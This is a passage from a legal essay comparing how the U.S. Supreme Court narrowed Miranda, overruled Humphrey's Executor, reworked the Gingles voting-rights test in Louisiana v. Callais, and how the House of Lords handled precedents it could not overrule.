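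Kamisar (2012), in *The Rise, Decline and Fall (?) of Miranda*, uses *Thompkins* as an example of how the Court had "seriously weakened" *Miranda*. He reports that even some liberal commentators wanted to retire it respectfully, but he doubts that legislatures would protect suspects if it were gone.

In *Vega v. Tekoh* (2022), a hospital worker sued a sheriff's deputy who had questioned him about a sexual assault without giving *Miranda* warnings. Prosecutors used his written statement at trial, but the jury acquitted him. The Court held 6–3 that he could not claim damages, because violating *Miranda* does not in itself violate the Fifth Amendment. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in dissent that someone might spend years in prison because a court wrongly admitted an unwarned statement, and then have no remedy for the harm.

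After *Vega*, the police must still warn a suspect in custody if the prosecution is to use his answers as its main evidence, unless the public safety exception applies. They must stop questioning him if he clearly says he wants to remain silent. Under *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), if he clearly asks for a lawyer, they may not resume questioning until he has one with him or starts the conversation again. They may not deliberately withhold the warnings until after he confesses. A confession obtained by actual coercion is inadmissible for any purpose, and the person coerced may still sue.

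Ernesto Miranda would therefore still win his case. But an officer who leaves out the warnings now risks little more than making the answer unusable in the prosecution's main case, and the answer may still lead to a gun or a witness, or deter the defendant from testifying.

### *Humphrey's Executor* from 1935 to 2025

The other line of cases began when the Court narrowed *Myers v. United States* (1926). In *Myers*, the Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and the opinion described a power over executive officers in general. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. A statute allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and in 1935 the Court unanimously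 ruled for his estate. It limited *Myers* to its holding about postmasters and reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial in character, so its members exercised no part of the president's executive power.

The Court applied *Humphrey's* in 1958 to a commission that settled war claims. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it replaced the old reason with a new test and extended the protection to an independent prosecutor. It also weakened the original justification by conceding that the Federal Trade Commission's powers, even those of 1935, would now be considered executive "at least to some degree". Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, said that the Court had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles".

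The reach of *Humphrey's* began to shrink in 2010 with *Free Enterprise Fund*. Securities commissioners could remove the members of a board that supervises auditors only for cause, and the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. The Court accepted one layer of protection but not two. In *Seila Law* (2020) it accepted protection for the members of a commission but not for the single director of a consumer finance agency. It redescribed *Humphrey's* as an exception for expert commissions that do not wield substantial executive power, and said that the 1935 view of the trade commission had not withstood the test of time. Yet it also said that it "need not and do[es] not revisit" its earlier decisions, and three justices in the majority suggested that Congress could cure the problem by giving the agency several heads.

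In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), lawyers defended the removal protection of a housing finance agency's single director by arguing that the agency had less power than the one in *Seila Law*. The Court replied that the breadth of an agency's authority did not settle the matter. Less powerful agencies could no longer rely on that argument, but *Collins* left the rule for multimember commissions unchanged. The Supreme Court had not yet struck down removal protection for any commission whose members the president appoints.

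That changed through the Court's emergency orders. In May 2025 it temporarily let President Donald Trump's dismissal of members of two agencies take effect. One agency deals with labour disputes and the other with the civil service. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* noted that the majority had not overturned the 1935 decision. In July the Court issued a similar order about the consumer product safety agency.

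The next case concerned the trade commission itself. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his priorities. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the dismissal take effect because *Humphrey's* was about the same commission. It thought the government had "no likelihood of success", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In September the Supreme Court overrode the appeals court without written explanation. For the next nine months Slaughter was out of her job, although she was in the same position as Humphrey and *Humphrey's* was still a precedent.

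### The overruling

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended this line of cases by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The trade commission makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court counts all of this as executive power. *Humphrey's* protected only agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", so it "flunked even its own test". Roberts kept the observation that an agency with no executive power need not answer to the president, but added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

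This reverses the usual pattern, because the Court kept a sentence of the old reasoning and discarded the result. Roberts wrote that later cases had "all but limited [*Humphrey's*] to its facts", but confining the case to its facts would have protected the trade commission above all. The part that remains protects little. Roberts's examples of bodies that Congress has chartered without giving them executive power included the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University.

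Roberts's main argument about precedent was that keeping *Humphrey's* "would require us to depart from almost every case on the subject" since then. Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that each of those cases had left it "firmly in place". Both have a point, because Sotomayor's reply concerns the results of those cases and Roberts's argument concerns their reasoning. The Court could have kept *Humphrey's* without disturbing any of the results the majority relied on, since a rule for commissions is compatible with striking down two layers of protection or a single protected director. But it would have conflicted with the later cases' reasoning, in which dismissal at will was the rule and *Humphrey's* a doubtful exception. Roberts's argument therefore works only if reasons bind as well as results, and anyone who gives the later cases' reasons such weight must explain why the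 reasons of *Humphrey's* deserved so little.

Sotomayor also objected that the majority was overriding what Congress had built on the precedent. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House of Representatives amended the labour relations board bill to follow *Humphrey's*, and Congress later created dozens of similar agencies. Roberts answered that Congress had no legitimate interest in relying on a power that belonged to the president. Sotomayor called this backwards, because stare decisis exists to protect reliance on decisions that a later court thinks wrong.

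### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices upheld the protection from dismissal that Congress gives the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The Court let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, mainly because he had given her no proper notice or chance to reply. The government had not disputed that the protection was constitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did. Roberts answered that the first Congress had shielded a national bank from presidential control because politicians should not manipulate the currency, and that the Federal Reserve continued that tradition. The Court added that Congress could not necessarily give the Federal Reserve new powers remote from monetary policy.

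The governors' protection once rested partly on *Humphrey's*. Sotomayor recounts in her *Slaughter* dissent that in 1935 Congress waited for the decision, heard from witnesses that it supplied "ample legal grounds", and then reaffirmed the protection. *Humphrey's* no longer stands, and the governors have kept their protection for a different reason.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and reports Justice Amy Coney Barrett's view that the two decisions are in "serious tension". Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The Court has not decided whether history can protect other bodies. It expressly left aside the Tax Court and similar tribunals, and it did not settle the position of lower-ranking officials.

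### Friedman's charge and Re's defence

Barry Friedman made the best-known case against this way of treating precedents in *The Wages of Stealth Overruling* (2010), which took *Miranda* as its main example. Its abstract, reproduced in Blackman's *Stealth Overruling & Much Ado About Dictum* (2010), refers to the "gradual overruling" of that decision. Friedman objects only when the justices know that a distinction is unfaithful to the precedent's rationale, or that they are reducing the precedent to almost nothing. The ABA Journal's *Dead Precedents* quotes him as saying that they are "perfectly aware that they are overruling, but hide the fact".

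According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Friedman concludes that the justices want to avoid the publicity of an open overruling. He rejects the explanations that they are merely being cautious or are compromising to get five votes. The justices signal to judges and the police that the law has changed, while letting the public believe that it has not. Friedman identifies three harms. The law becomes incoherent, so lower courts struggle to treat like cases alike. Officials learn that they can evade the precedent. And the public loses its chance to argue with the Court about what the Constitution means.

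Re denies that narrowing is especially stealthy. The Court can overrule a precedent without the public noticing, as it did in 2009 with one on questioning defendants who have asked for a lawyer, and it can narrow a precedent while the public is paying attention. In *Ledbetter* (2007), a case on the time limit for unequal pay claims, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read her dissent aloud, newspapers and politicians took up the complaint, and Congress changed the law. Re observes that nobody needed to mention the precedent the Court had arguably narrowed, because people cared about the decision's effect on workers. He thinks most people learn about the Court from politicians and journalists, who can read the dissents.

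He also argues that every recent justice has approved of narrowing. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), for example, five justices narrowed an older case to let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, and in 2012 a majority that included three of them narrowed another to forbid mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles. Re would therefore allow a court with the power to overrule its own decisions to narrow one that it thinks mistaken, if its reading is reasonable and consistent with the background principles of the law. He compares this to how judges read an ambiguous statute to avoid a conflict with the Constitution.

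His four kinds of narrowing differ in what the justices are trying to achieve:

| Kind | What the justices do | Re's example |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Cut back a decision to correct an error or try out another approach, without settling its fate | *Flast*, on taxpayers' suits |
| Narrowing rules | Trim a rule that states a sound principle too broadly | *Boumediene* |
| Narrowing to overrule | Weaken a decision before rejecting it | *Citizens United* (2010), on corporate spending in elections |
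| Aspirational | Read a new decision narrowly in dissent, hoping that later courts will agree | *Windsor* (2013), on federal recognition of same-sex marriage |

The last kind can fail. Roberts, dissenting in *Windsor*, stressed that the majority had not decided whether states must allow same-sex couples to marry, but two years later the Court held that they must.

### Did the dissents expose the change?

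Lawyers who read the opinions could see that neither *Miranda* nor *Humphrey's Executor* was intact. Brennan, Souter, Sotomayor and Kagan each said plainly what the Court was taking from *Miranda*, and Scalia announced the end of *Humphrey's* 38 years before it happened.

On what the public notices, the two lines favour Friedman more than Re's examples do. *Ledbetter* took away something that workers could see they had lost. Most people know *Miranda* only through the words of the warnings, which have hardly changed. A suspect still hears that he has the right to remain silent, and nobody has to tell him that he must speak up to claim it. Souter's and Sotomayor's dissents do not help him during questioning. Re is right that showing that overruling attracts more notice than narrowing would take careful statistical work, so Friedman's account of the justices' motives remains a conjecture. The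 *Jotwell* reviewer also doubts that public opinion influences the Court so strongly in the short run. But the law can mislead people about their rights whatever the justices' motives were.

In the *Humphrey's* line, the majority's assurances undercut the dissents. Scalia had called the precedent dead, but in 2020 the Court said that it was not revisiting its earlier decisions, and three justices told Congress that a commission would be acceptable. A legislator who relied on these statements to create a commission would have seen it lose its independence six years later. The same opinion also contained warnings, such as the remark about the test of time.

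### Did the law become incoherent?

The *Jotwell* review finds a contradiction in Friedman's account, which says both that judges and the police understand the Court's message well and that the law leaves them confused. The *Miranda* cases suggest that both can be true, because the instructions to police are fairly clear while the reasons for them no longer fit together. An officer can learn from a list how an unwarned answer may be used. But after *Dickerson* the warnings are a constitutional rule, and after *Vega* breaking that rule does not necessarily violate the Constitution. The two decisions can be reconciled if the Constitution authorises the Court to impose safeguards that go beyond the right itself, though that is far from Warren's reasoning.

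When the reasons for a precedent are unclear, courts have trouble with questions that earlier cases did not answer. Before *Vega*, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a suspect could sue over missing *Miranda* warnings. *Dickerson* gave judges good grounds to allow such suits, while *Tucker* and *Patane* gave them good grounds to reject them.

Something similar happened to *Humphrey's*. Roberts listed the ways lower court judges had read it: as covering all commissions, only those with a balance of parties, only those with a little executive power, or only those that closely resembled the trade commission of 1935. Sotomayor blamed the confusion on the Court's emergency orders, but they can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four judicial opinions on Roberts's list are older than the first order, of May 2025. She is right, though, that judges had a workable rule for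 decades, and the Court's own narrowing seems a likelier source of the doubt than any flaw the judges had found in the rule.

### Was each step a reasonable reading?

Several steps pass Re's test comfortably. In *Harris*, the Court treated a remark in *Miranda* as dictum because the facts of *Miranda* did not require it, and the Court had already allowed prosecutors to contradict defendants with illegally seized evidence. Re says that *Patane*, Friedman's central example, can easily qualify. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being compelled to be witnesses against themselves, and a pistol is not testimony. Souter objected that officers have less reason to give the warnings if the pistol can still be used as evidence, so a reading can fit the constitutional text and still defeat the purpose of the precedent.

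*Thompkins* is a harder case. Warren had written that courts may not presume that a suspect gave up his rights merely because he was silent after the warnings or because he eventually confessed. The prosecution in *Thompkins* had the warnings, a long silence and a one-word answer. The Court's reading is strained when compared with the 1966 opinion alone. But by 2010 the Court had also held that a suspect could give up his rights by conduct and that a request for a lawyer must be clear, and the reading looks reasonable in light of those cases.

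One weakness in Re's test is that each narrowing becomes part of the background against which judges measure the next, so a series of reasonable steps can lead to a reading that would have been unreasonable as a single step. A court could guard against this by comparing each new reading with the original decision as well as with the latest version of it. Re might answer that a court with the power to overrule may go that far, and that short steps give it time to change its mind, as the Supreme Court did to a small extent in *Seibert*.

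### Did narrowing prepare the overruling?

Narrowing *Humphrey's* plainly helped prepare for its overruling. One of Roberts's grounds for overruling it was its inconsistency with later cases, which arose because the Court had narrowed it. Preparing an overruling this way isn't always bad. The *Jotwell* review describes how the Court spent decades undermining *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had allowed racial segregation, until it was ready to be overruled.

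Scalia's dissent in *Dickerson* made nearly the same argument about *Miranda* in 2000 as Roberts made in *Slaughter*, but it won only two votes. Scalia maintained that *Harris*, *Tucker*, *Quarles* and *Elstad* made no sense if the Constitution required the warnings, so the Court should admit that it did not.

Part of the difference lies in what narrowing had left of each precedent. *Miranda* had lost much of its practical reach, so keeping it placed little burden on the police, and the warnings had become routine. *Humphrey's* had lost its reasons but kept most of its reach, because dozens of agencies still depended on it. A majority that objected to those agencies' independence could not get what it wanted by leaving the precedent alone. On this evidence, whether a precedent still prevents something the judges want is a better guide to whether they will overrule it than the number of times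 the court has narrowed it, which is a poor one.

The justices also chose how to use their own earlier opinions. Rehnquist had written *Tucker* and *Quarles*, but in *Dickerson* he declined to treat them as grounds for abandoning *Miranda*. Roberts had written *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, both of which left *Humphrey's* standing, and in *Slaughter* he cited them as reasons it had to be abandoned.

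## Replacing a legal test while keeping the old results: Louisiana v. Callais

On 29 April 2026, two months before it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. It rewrote the test that judges had used for forty years to decide when electoral maps unlawfully weaken a racial minority's votes, but said that it had overruled nothing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for six justices that the old framework needed only an update. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the other three, thought the update had destroyed the law it was supposed to apply.

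### The test before 2026

Kagan's dissent opens with an imaginary state of six districts. One is a circular county in the middle that is 90 per cent Black, and the five around it are 90 per cent white. Black residents mostly vote for Democrats and white residents for Republicans, so the circle elects a Democrat. The legislature then cuts the circle into six slices and joins each slice to a different white area. If Black residents are spread evenly, they now make up about 23 per cent of each district. They can still vote, but they no longer choose any of the state's six representatives, a loss that lawyers call vote dilution.

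Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 is the main federal protection against racial discrimination in voting. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the controlling opinion limited section 2 to deliberate discrimination. Congress disagreed, and in 1982 it amended section 2 to cover any practice that "results in" a denial or reduction of the right to vote on account of race. Under the amended section, members of a racial group have a claim if they have less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice, but no group has a right to seats in proportion to its numbers.

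In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), which concerned North Carolina districts that elected several members each, the Court turned these words into a test. Plaintiffs first had to show, usually with an example map, that the minority group was large and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district. They then had to show that the group voted together, and that the white majority voted as a bloc and usually defeated the group's candidates. If they succeeded, judges considered all the circumstances, including the state's history of discrimination, racial appeals in campaigns and the lasting effects of past discrimination on education and work. Under this test, the voters in Kagan's circle would have won easily.

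The Court reaffirmed the test in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023). Alabama's map gave Black voters a majority in only one of seven congressional districts, and a federal court had ordered the state to create a second in which they would have a majority or a fair chance of electing their preferred candidate. Alabama wanted judges to compare its map with the average of many maps that a computer had drawn without regard to race. The Court rejected that approach and upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority declined to "revise and reformulate" the test, said that liability under section 2 depended on discriminatory effects rather than intent, and added that Congress could change the law.

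### What *Callais* added

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and its 2022 map gave them a majority in one of six districts. A federal judge ruled that this probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The legislature expected the judge to impose a map that would unseat a Republican incumbent, so it drew its own map with a second majority-Black district, which ran some 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Another group of voters then sued, claiming that the state had sorted people by race in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires a compelling reason for doing so. Louisiana's reason was that the Act required the second district, so the Court had to decide whether it did.

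Alito concluded that it did not, because the plaintiffs in the earlier lawsuit had not met the test as he now restated it:

| What plaintiffs must show | Under *Gingles* | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| A possible district | An example map in which the group is a majority in a reasonably drawn district | They must also draw the map without using race, and it must serve all the state's lawful goals, including its party political ones, as well as the state's own map does |
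| Voting patterns | The group votes together, and the majority usually defeats its candidates | The analysis must control for party, so a racial difference counts only if party loyalty does not explain it |
| Circumstances as a whole | Past and present discrimination and its lasting effects | Judges must focus on present-day intentional discrimination and give the rest much less weight |

Alito relied mainly on the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress was enforcing when it passed the Act and which forbids only purposeful discrimination. He therefore read section 2 to make a state liable only when the evidence supports a strong inference that it drew its district lines to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. He wrote that a claim would still succeed, for example, if a computer applying the state's own criteria produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the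 state had no legitimate reason for rejecting them all.

He also listed four changes since 1986. Black registration and turnout in the South had risen to match those of white voters. The southern states had developed a real two-party system, in which race was often correlated with party. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court had ruled that federal judges cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour a party. And computers had made it easy to produce alternative maps.

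The Louisiana plaintiffs failed every step of this version of the test. Their example maps endangered the incumbent the state wanted to protect, their voting analysis did not control for party, and much of their other evidence was historical.

### How the majority fitted the old cases to the new test

A court that replaces a test can soften the change by showing that the old winners would still win, as the Supreme Court did in *Morrison v. Olson*. In *Callais*, Alito did this only partly for *Gingles*. In the part of North Carolina at issue in *Gingles*, the Democratic primary effectively decided who took office, and most white voters supported no Black candidate even in the primary. Party could not explain a difference within one party, so Alito called the case a good example of how plaintiffs can prove racial voting patterns. He did not say whether the same plaintiffs could have produced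 the example map he now required, or whether their evidence of wider circumstances would have been enough.

He took something that happened to be true of *Gingles* and made it a condition for winning later cases. Horty calls this negative distinguishing.

Alito distinguished *Milligan* by arguing that it had decided only whether Alabama's computer benchmark required a change in the law. Alabama had not defended its map on partisan grounds, so the Court had not considered whether plaintiffs must separate race from politics. It also had not discussed the Fourteenth Amendment or settled how long race-based districting could continue. Alito wrote that the Court had "not overruled" *Milligan*, but he never said that the Alabama plaintiffs would have won under the new test, and he cited their example maps to illustrate evidence that was no longer sufficient by itself.

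### Kagan's reply

Kagan's main objection was that the majority had turned a ban on discriminatory results back into a ban on discriminatory motives, an approach Congress had rejected in 1982. If the legislature in her imaginary state says it cut up the circle to get six safe Republican seats, the plaintiffs' example map must now have six Republican seats too. But any map with a majority-Black district has a Democratic seat, so the plaintiffs cannot draw a map that has both six Republican seats and a majority-Black district. Wherever race and party are closely correlated, she wrote, states have "an automatic political-gerrymandering defense".

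Kagan also disputed the claim that plaintiffs could still win on facts like those in *Gingles*. The government's lawyer had suggested that section 2 would still help in a place like Harlem, where Black, Hispanic and white residents mostly vote Democratic but prefer different candidates. She replied that a state could say it had drawn the lines to protect an incumbent, who was the Black voters' choice, or to preserve the core of an old district. An example map that gave the other voters a better chance would not serve that goal as well, so their claim would fail before a judge looked at voting patterns.

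She thought controlling for party was almost self-defeating. Voters in most places express their racial divisions by supporting different parties, so plaintiffs would have to prove polarised voting after removing most of the polarisation from their evidence. She added that the majority had borrowed the duty to disentangle race and politics from racial gerrymandering cases. The central question in those cases is the state's purpose, because the plaintiffs complain that it sorted them by race, whereas plaintiffs who claim vote dilution complain about the effect on their votes.

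On *Milligan*, she argued that the Court had reaffirmed the entire *Gingles* framework as well as rejecting Alabama's benchmark. Alito's dissent in that case had proposed reinterpreting the framework, and the majority had rejected the proposal in a footnote citing stare decisis. The benchmark and the new requirements also both served to excuse a state that could offer a race-neutral reason for its map, so the Court's 2023 answer, that section 2 liability depends on effects, ruled out both.

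The Court gives extra protection to precedents that interpret statutes, because Congress can correct them. Kagan quoted an earlier opinion requiring a "superspecial justification" for abandoning one, and noted that the majority did not mention this doctrine. She did not think the four developments supplied such a justification. Members of Congress had heard in 1982 that race and party increasingly went together. Section 2 already adjusts to social change, since plaintiffs cannot meet the *Gingles* conditions where neighbourhoods have integrated or voters of different races support the same candidates. And in *Rucho* the Court had said only that federal judges were not competent to police partisan gerrymanders, while conceding that such gerrymanders were incompatible with democratic principles.

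All four developments also came before *Milligan*, in which the parties' experts generated more than two million maps. They may be reasons to reconsider a 1986 decision, but they do not explain why the Court reaffirmed the test in 2023 and changed it in 2026. The majority can answer only that nobody asked it the right question in 2023.

### The majority's answer

Alito denied that the new test required plaintiffs to prove intent. He said they needed only to show circumstances from which a judge could strongly infer it. Kagan wrote that this would be welcome news if lower courts took it seriously, but she doubted they would after reading the rest of his opinion. Alito also pointed out that Kagan had herself written an opinion requiring plaintiffs to disentangle race from politics, though that was in a racial gerrymandering case.

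Last, he argued that respect for precedent "cannot be a one-way street" and that the dissenters were themselves "at war with key precedents". Kagan had called *Rucho* a mistake and criticised two decisions, from 2013 and 2021, that had weakened other parts of the Voting Rights Act.

This charge of inconsistency is weak. A judge may think a precedent wrong and still apply it, and Kagan could rule for the Louisiana plaintiffs without disobeying any of the three decisions. But Alito had a better argument about *Rucho*. If a Republican legislature splits up a Democratic area, no federal court will hear white residents' complaint that the map is partisan. Black residents, however, might have had a remedy against the same map under the old section 2 test, and their party would have benefited. Kagan answers that Congress chose to protect racial minorities in particular, and that a state's partisan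 motive does not reduce their injury.

### Distinguishing, narrowing or overruling?

The case for calling this distinguishing is strongest for *Milligan*. Courts normally decide the questions the parties raise, and Louisiana openly said it was protecting Republican incumbents, whereas Alabama had claimed no such aim. Lamond's test of a fair distinction allows a later court to rely on a new fact, such as a declared political goal. If the majority had required plaintiffs to answer only a political goal that the state had declared, "distinguishing" would have been a reasonable description.

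But two of the new requirements apply whether or not a state declares a political goal. Plaintiffs must always control for party when they analyse voting, although race and party were also correlated in Alabama, the state in *Milligan*. They must also draw their example maps without using race. This second requirement conflicts with *Milligan* less directly, because only four justices joined the passage rejecting such a rule, but the Court still upheld an order that depended on the plaintiffs' maps.

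Those who call the decision an overruling can cite a member of the majority as well as the dissenters. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined Alito's opinion in full, wrote separately that the Court should never have read section 2 as it had, and that the decision "should largely put an end" to a "disastrous misadventure". In Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang*, a critic of the decision argues that the Court has reduced section 2 to the constitutional ban on purposeful dilution. If so, the Court has replaced the principle that effects are enough to prove a violation with a contrary one.

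Overruling, however, has to be open, and Alito said the Court was not overruling. The April decision is best described as narrowing. On its best reading, *Milligan* covered Louisiana's situation, and the Court had evidently seen the connection, since it held an earlier Louisiana appeal until it had decided *Milligan*. In April it declined to apply the test as *Milligan* had stated it, but overruled neither precedent. This narrowing is extreme and probably fails Re's test, because it is hard to find a reasonable reading of *Milligan* that leaves out what the Court said about effects. Friedman's word "stealth" suits the majority's mild wording, but a 48-page dissent made the change hard to miss.

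### What happened to Alabama's map

The Alabama plaintiffs were soon back before the Court that had ruled for them.

After losing in the Supreme Court in 2023, Alabama's legislature passed a new map that again had only one majority-Black district. The speaker of the state house noted that the Court's vote had been five to four, so "there's just one judge that needed to see something different". The federal district court barred this map too and imposed its own for the 2024 election, in which Shomari Figures, a Democrat, won the redrawn second district. In 2025, after an eleven-day trial, the district court found that the legislature's map diluted Black votes and that the dilution was intentional.

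On 11 May 2026, twelve days after *Callais*, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside that judgment in *Allen v. Caster* (2026) and told the lower court to reconsider. Voting in the primary had already begun. *U.S. Supreme Court sides with Alabama, clears Legislature's congressional map* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Alabama discarded the votes for Congress in four districts and scheduled a new primary there for August. On 26 May the lower court barred the map again, finding that *Callais* had not undermined its conclusion about intent. A week later the Supreme Court suspended that order, with three justices dissenting.

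The majority briefly explained its reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an unsigned order with the same name as the 2023 decision. It said the lower court had failed to presume that the legislature acted in good faith, and had treated the state's disagreement with an earlier ruling as evidence of racial hostility. It said the lower court had also departed from *Callais*. In the majority's view, the plaintiffs' map was worse than the state's at keeping the Gulf Coast together and avoiding contests between sitting members, and the lower court had counted party differences as evidence of racial voting.

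None of these reasons depended on a partisan goal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Alabama's list of criteria did not mention party, and that neither of the legislators who led the process had testified to a partisan purpose. In April, Alito had distinguished *Milligan* partly because Alabama had not defended its map as partisan. In June there was still almost no evidence that the map was partisan, but the plaintiffs lost. Sotomayor argued that if *Milligan* was still good law, it had to apply to the people who had won it.

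The majority can reply, on technical grounds, that *Milligan* concerned the 2021 map, which nobody has revived, and that the June 2026 order concerned the replacement map and was only temporary, since it would lapse if the Court dismissed the state's appeal or upheld the lower court. But the replacement had the feature that had made the first map unlawful, and Alabama used that map in the 2026 election. On that reasoning, *Milligan* protects the plaintiffs who won it only against a map that the state no longer wants. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Alabama Use Republican-Friendly House Map* says *Callais* threw out the legal underpinnings of the 2023 ruling.

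How secure an old result was also depended on the kind of order the court had made. A change in the law does not bring back Brandt's fine once a court has cancelled it, but a state barred from using a map can ask the court to reconsider whenever the test changes, because the order governs future elections. In *Callais* the Court gave people who had won under the *Gingles* test no assurance like the one in *Loper Bright*. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, noted that by 8 June the Supreme Court had set aside several injunctions under the Act and sent the cases back for reconsideration.

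Reporters expected the new map to give Figures's seat to the Republicans, but on 3 November he kept it by 53.8 to 46.2 per cent (Knowles, 2026, *Shomari Figures defeats Rhett Marques, 53.8% to 46.2%*). The district was less favourable to him than the court-ordered one that *Milligan* had led to, which he won in 2024, but no Republican running for statewide office carried it (Everett, 2026, *Not a single statewide Republican won in Alabama's 2nd Congressional District*). This is some evidence against the prediction that Black voters would lose their representative at once. It was also a very good year for Democrats nationally, so the result is weak evidence of how the district will vote in an ordinary year. *How Black Organizers Overcame Alabama's Latest Gerrymandering Effort* (Tensley, 2026) credits the victory to years of organising and reports activists' warnings that it does not make the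 map any less discriminatory.

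## Interpreters who may not overrule

The US Supreme Court could have overruled *Milligan* but narrowed it instead. Some interpreters do not have that choice. Between 1898 and 1966 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, refused to overrule itself. American lower courts may not overrule the Supreme Court. The later rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, could not declare their predecessors' rulings wrong. All of them disliked some of the rulings that bound them, and their responses are evidence of how an interpreter bound by permanently fixed rulings might behave.

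### The House of Lords from 1898 to 1966

In *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898), a tramway company wanted the House of Lords to reconsider how much a council had to pay for its line. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, refused, holding that the House's decisions on points of law bound the House itself, so a proposition of law stood until Parliament changed it. He conceded that this might cause hardship in particular cases, but thought that a smaller evil than the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting parties reargue every settled question. Viscount Simon, a later Lord Chancellor, defended the rule in a 1943 address, arguing that a proposition the House had laid down was no longer wrong, because it was the law, and that anyone who wanted a different law should look to legislation.

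The judges could still decide what their precedents covered. In *Addie v Dumbreck* (1929), a four-year-old boy had been killed by a colliery's haulage machinery in a field where children often played. The House held that the company owed no duty of care to a trespasser and would have been liable only for harming him deliberately or recklessly. A year later, in *Excelsior Wire Rope v Callan*, two children injured by another haulage system won their case in the House. The judges stressed that when the company's men started the engine, they knew children were very likely to be at the wheel. This was a fair distinction, since the 1929 rule allowed claims for recklessness. But it made a child's claim depend on how likely a company thought it was that somebody was playing there, and the House never had to discuss whether the 1929 rule was too harsh.

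Lord Reid, a Scottish judge who sat in the House from 1948, took a strict view of the duty to follow precedent. In 1952 he wrote that however hard it was to find the ratio of an earlier decision, the House had to find it and apply it to any case that it could not reasonably distinguish. Ten years later, in *Scruttons v Midland Silicones* (1962), he took a less strict view. A shipping company had agreed with its customer to limit its liability for damage to a drum of chemicals. The dock firm that damaged the drum had no contract with the customer but claimed the same limit. It cited a 1924 decision in which the House had let shipowners rely on a contract between other parties.

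Reid thought the House could question or limit at least three classes of decision:

- those whose ratio was obscure
- those out of line with other authorities or with established principles
- those whose ratio was much wider than the case required

Only the last ground looks like ordinary distinguishing. It resembles the strict view of precedent that Llewellyn described. Limiting a decision because it conflicts with principle is more radical, because it lets a judge limit a decision for being wrong, which is close to what the 1898 rule forbade. Reid declined to look for a ratio in the 1924 decision and treated it as an "anomalous and unexplained exception" to the principle that strangers cannot rely on a contract. He came close to confining it to its facts. The dock firm lost, and the 1924 decision stood. In the same speech, Reid complained that the 1898 rule was too rigid and did not even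 produce certainty.

On 26 July 1966 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, announced the end of the rule in the Practice Statement. He said that adhering too rigidly to precedent might lead to injustice in a particular case and might "unduly restrict the proper development of the law" (Hansard, 1966). The House would normally still follow its decisions but would depart from one when this appeared right. It would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The law report names ten judges, including Lords Reid and Denning (House of Lords, 1966). The House may have made the change by announcement because a judgment to the same effect would have contradicted the 1898 decision while that decision still bound the judges.

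The House used its new power for the first time in 1972. A six-year-old boy had trespassed onto a live electric railway line through a fence that had been in disrepair for months. The House held that the railway owed him a limited duty of care, and overruled *Addie*. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, counts 14 cases between 1966 and 2009 in which the House overruled itself and a judge in the majority cited the Practice Statement, or about one every three years. Alan Paterson puts the number at almost 25. The Supreme Court, which replaced the House in 2009, had explicitly used the power three times by March 2024.

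After 1966 the judges waited six years to overrule a decision and then moved slowly, which suggests that the old rule had not held back many changes they wanted. They may already have distinguished the worst decisions until these did little harm, or Parliament may have dealt with them. The judges were also cautious. In 1973 Reid voted to keep a 1961 decision on the crime of conspiring to corrupt public morals, although he had dissented from it and still thought it wrong.

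Burrows also found that the House and its successor had overruled several decisions without mentioning the Practice Statement. In 2018 the Supreme Court overruled a House of Lords decision on compound interest this way, saving the tax authorities some £4–5 billion. Burrows, who is a judge of the Court and was one of the tax authorities' lawyers in that case, suggests that the silence may have drawn attention away from the power to overrule, or spared judges the awkwardness of overruling colleagues. He thinks the Court should always say when it is using the power. But he does not think it overrules a decision, or needs to mention the power, when it rejects only the deeper reasoning and keeps the rule that explains the result.

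### Narrowing from below

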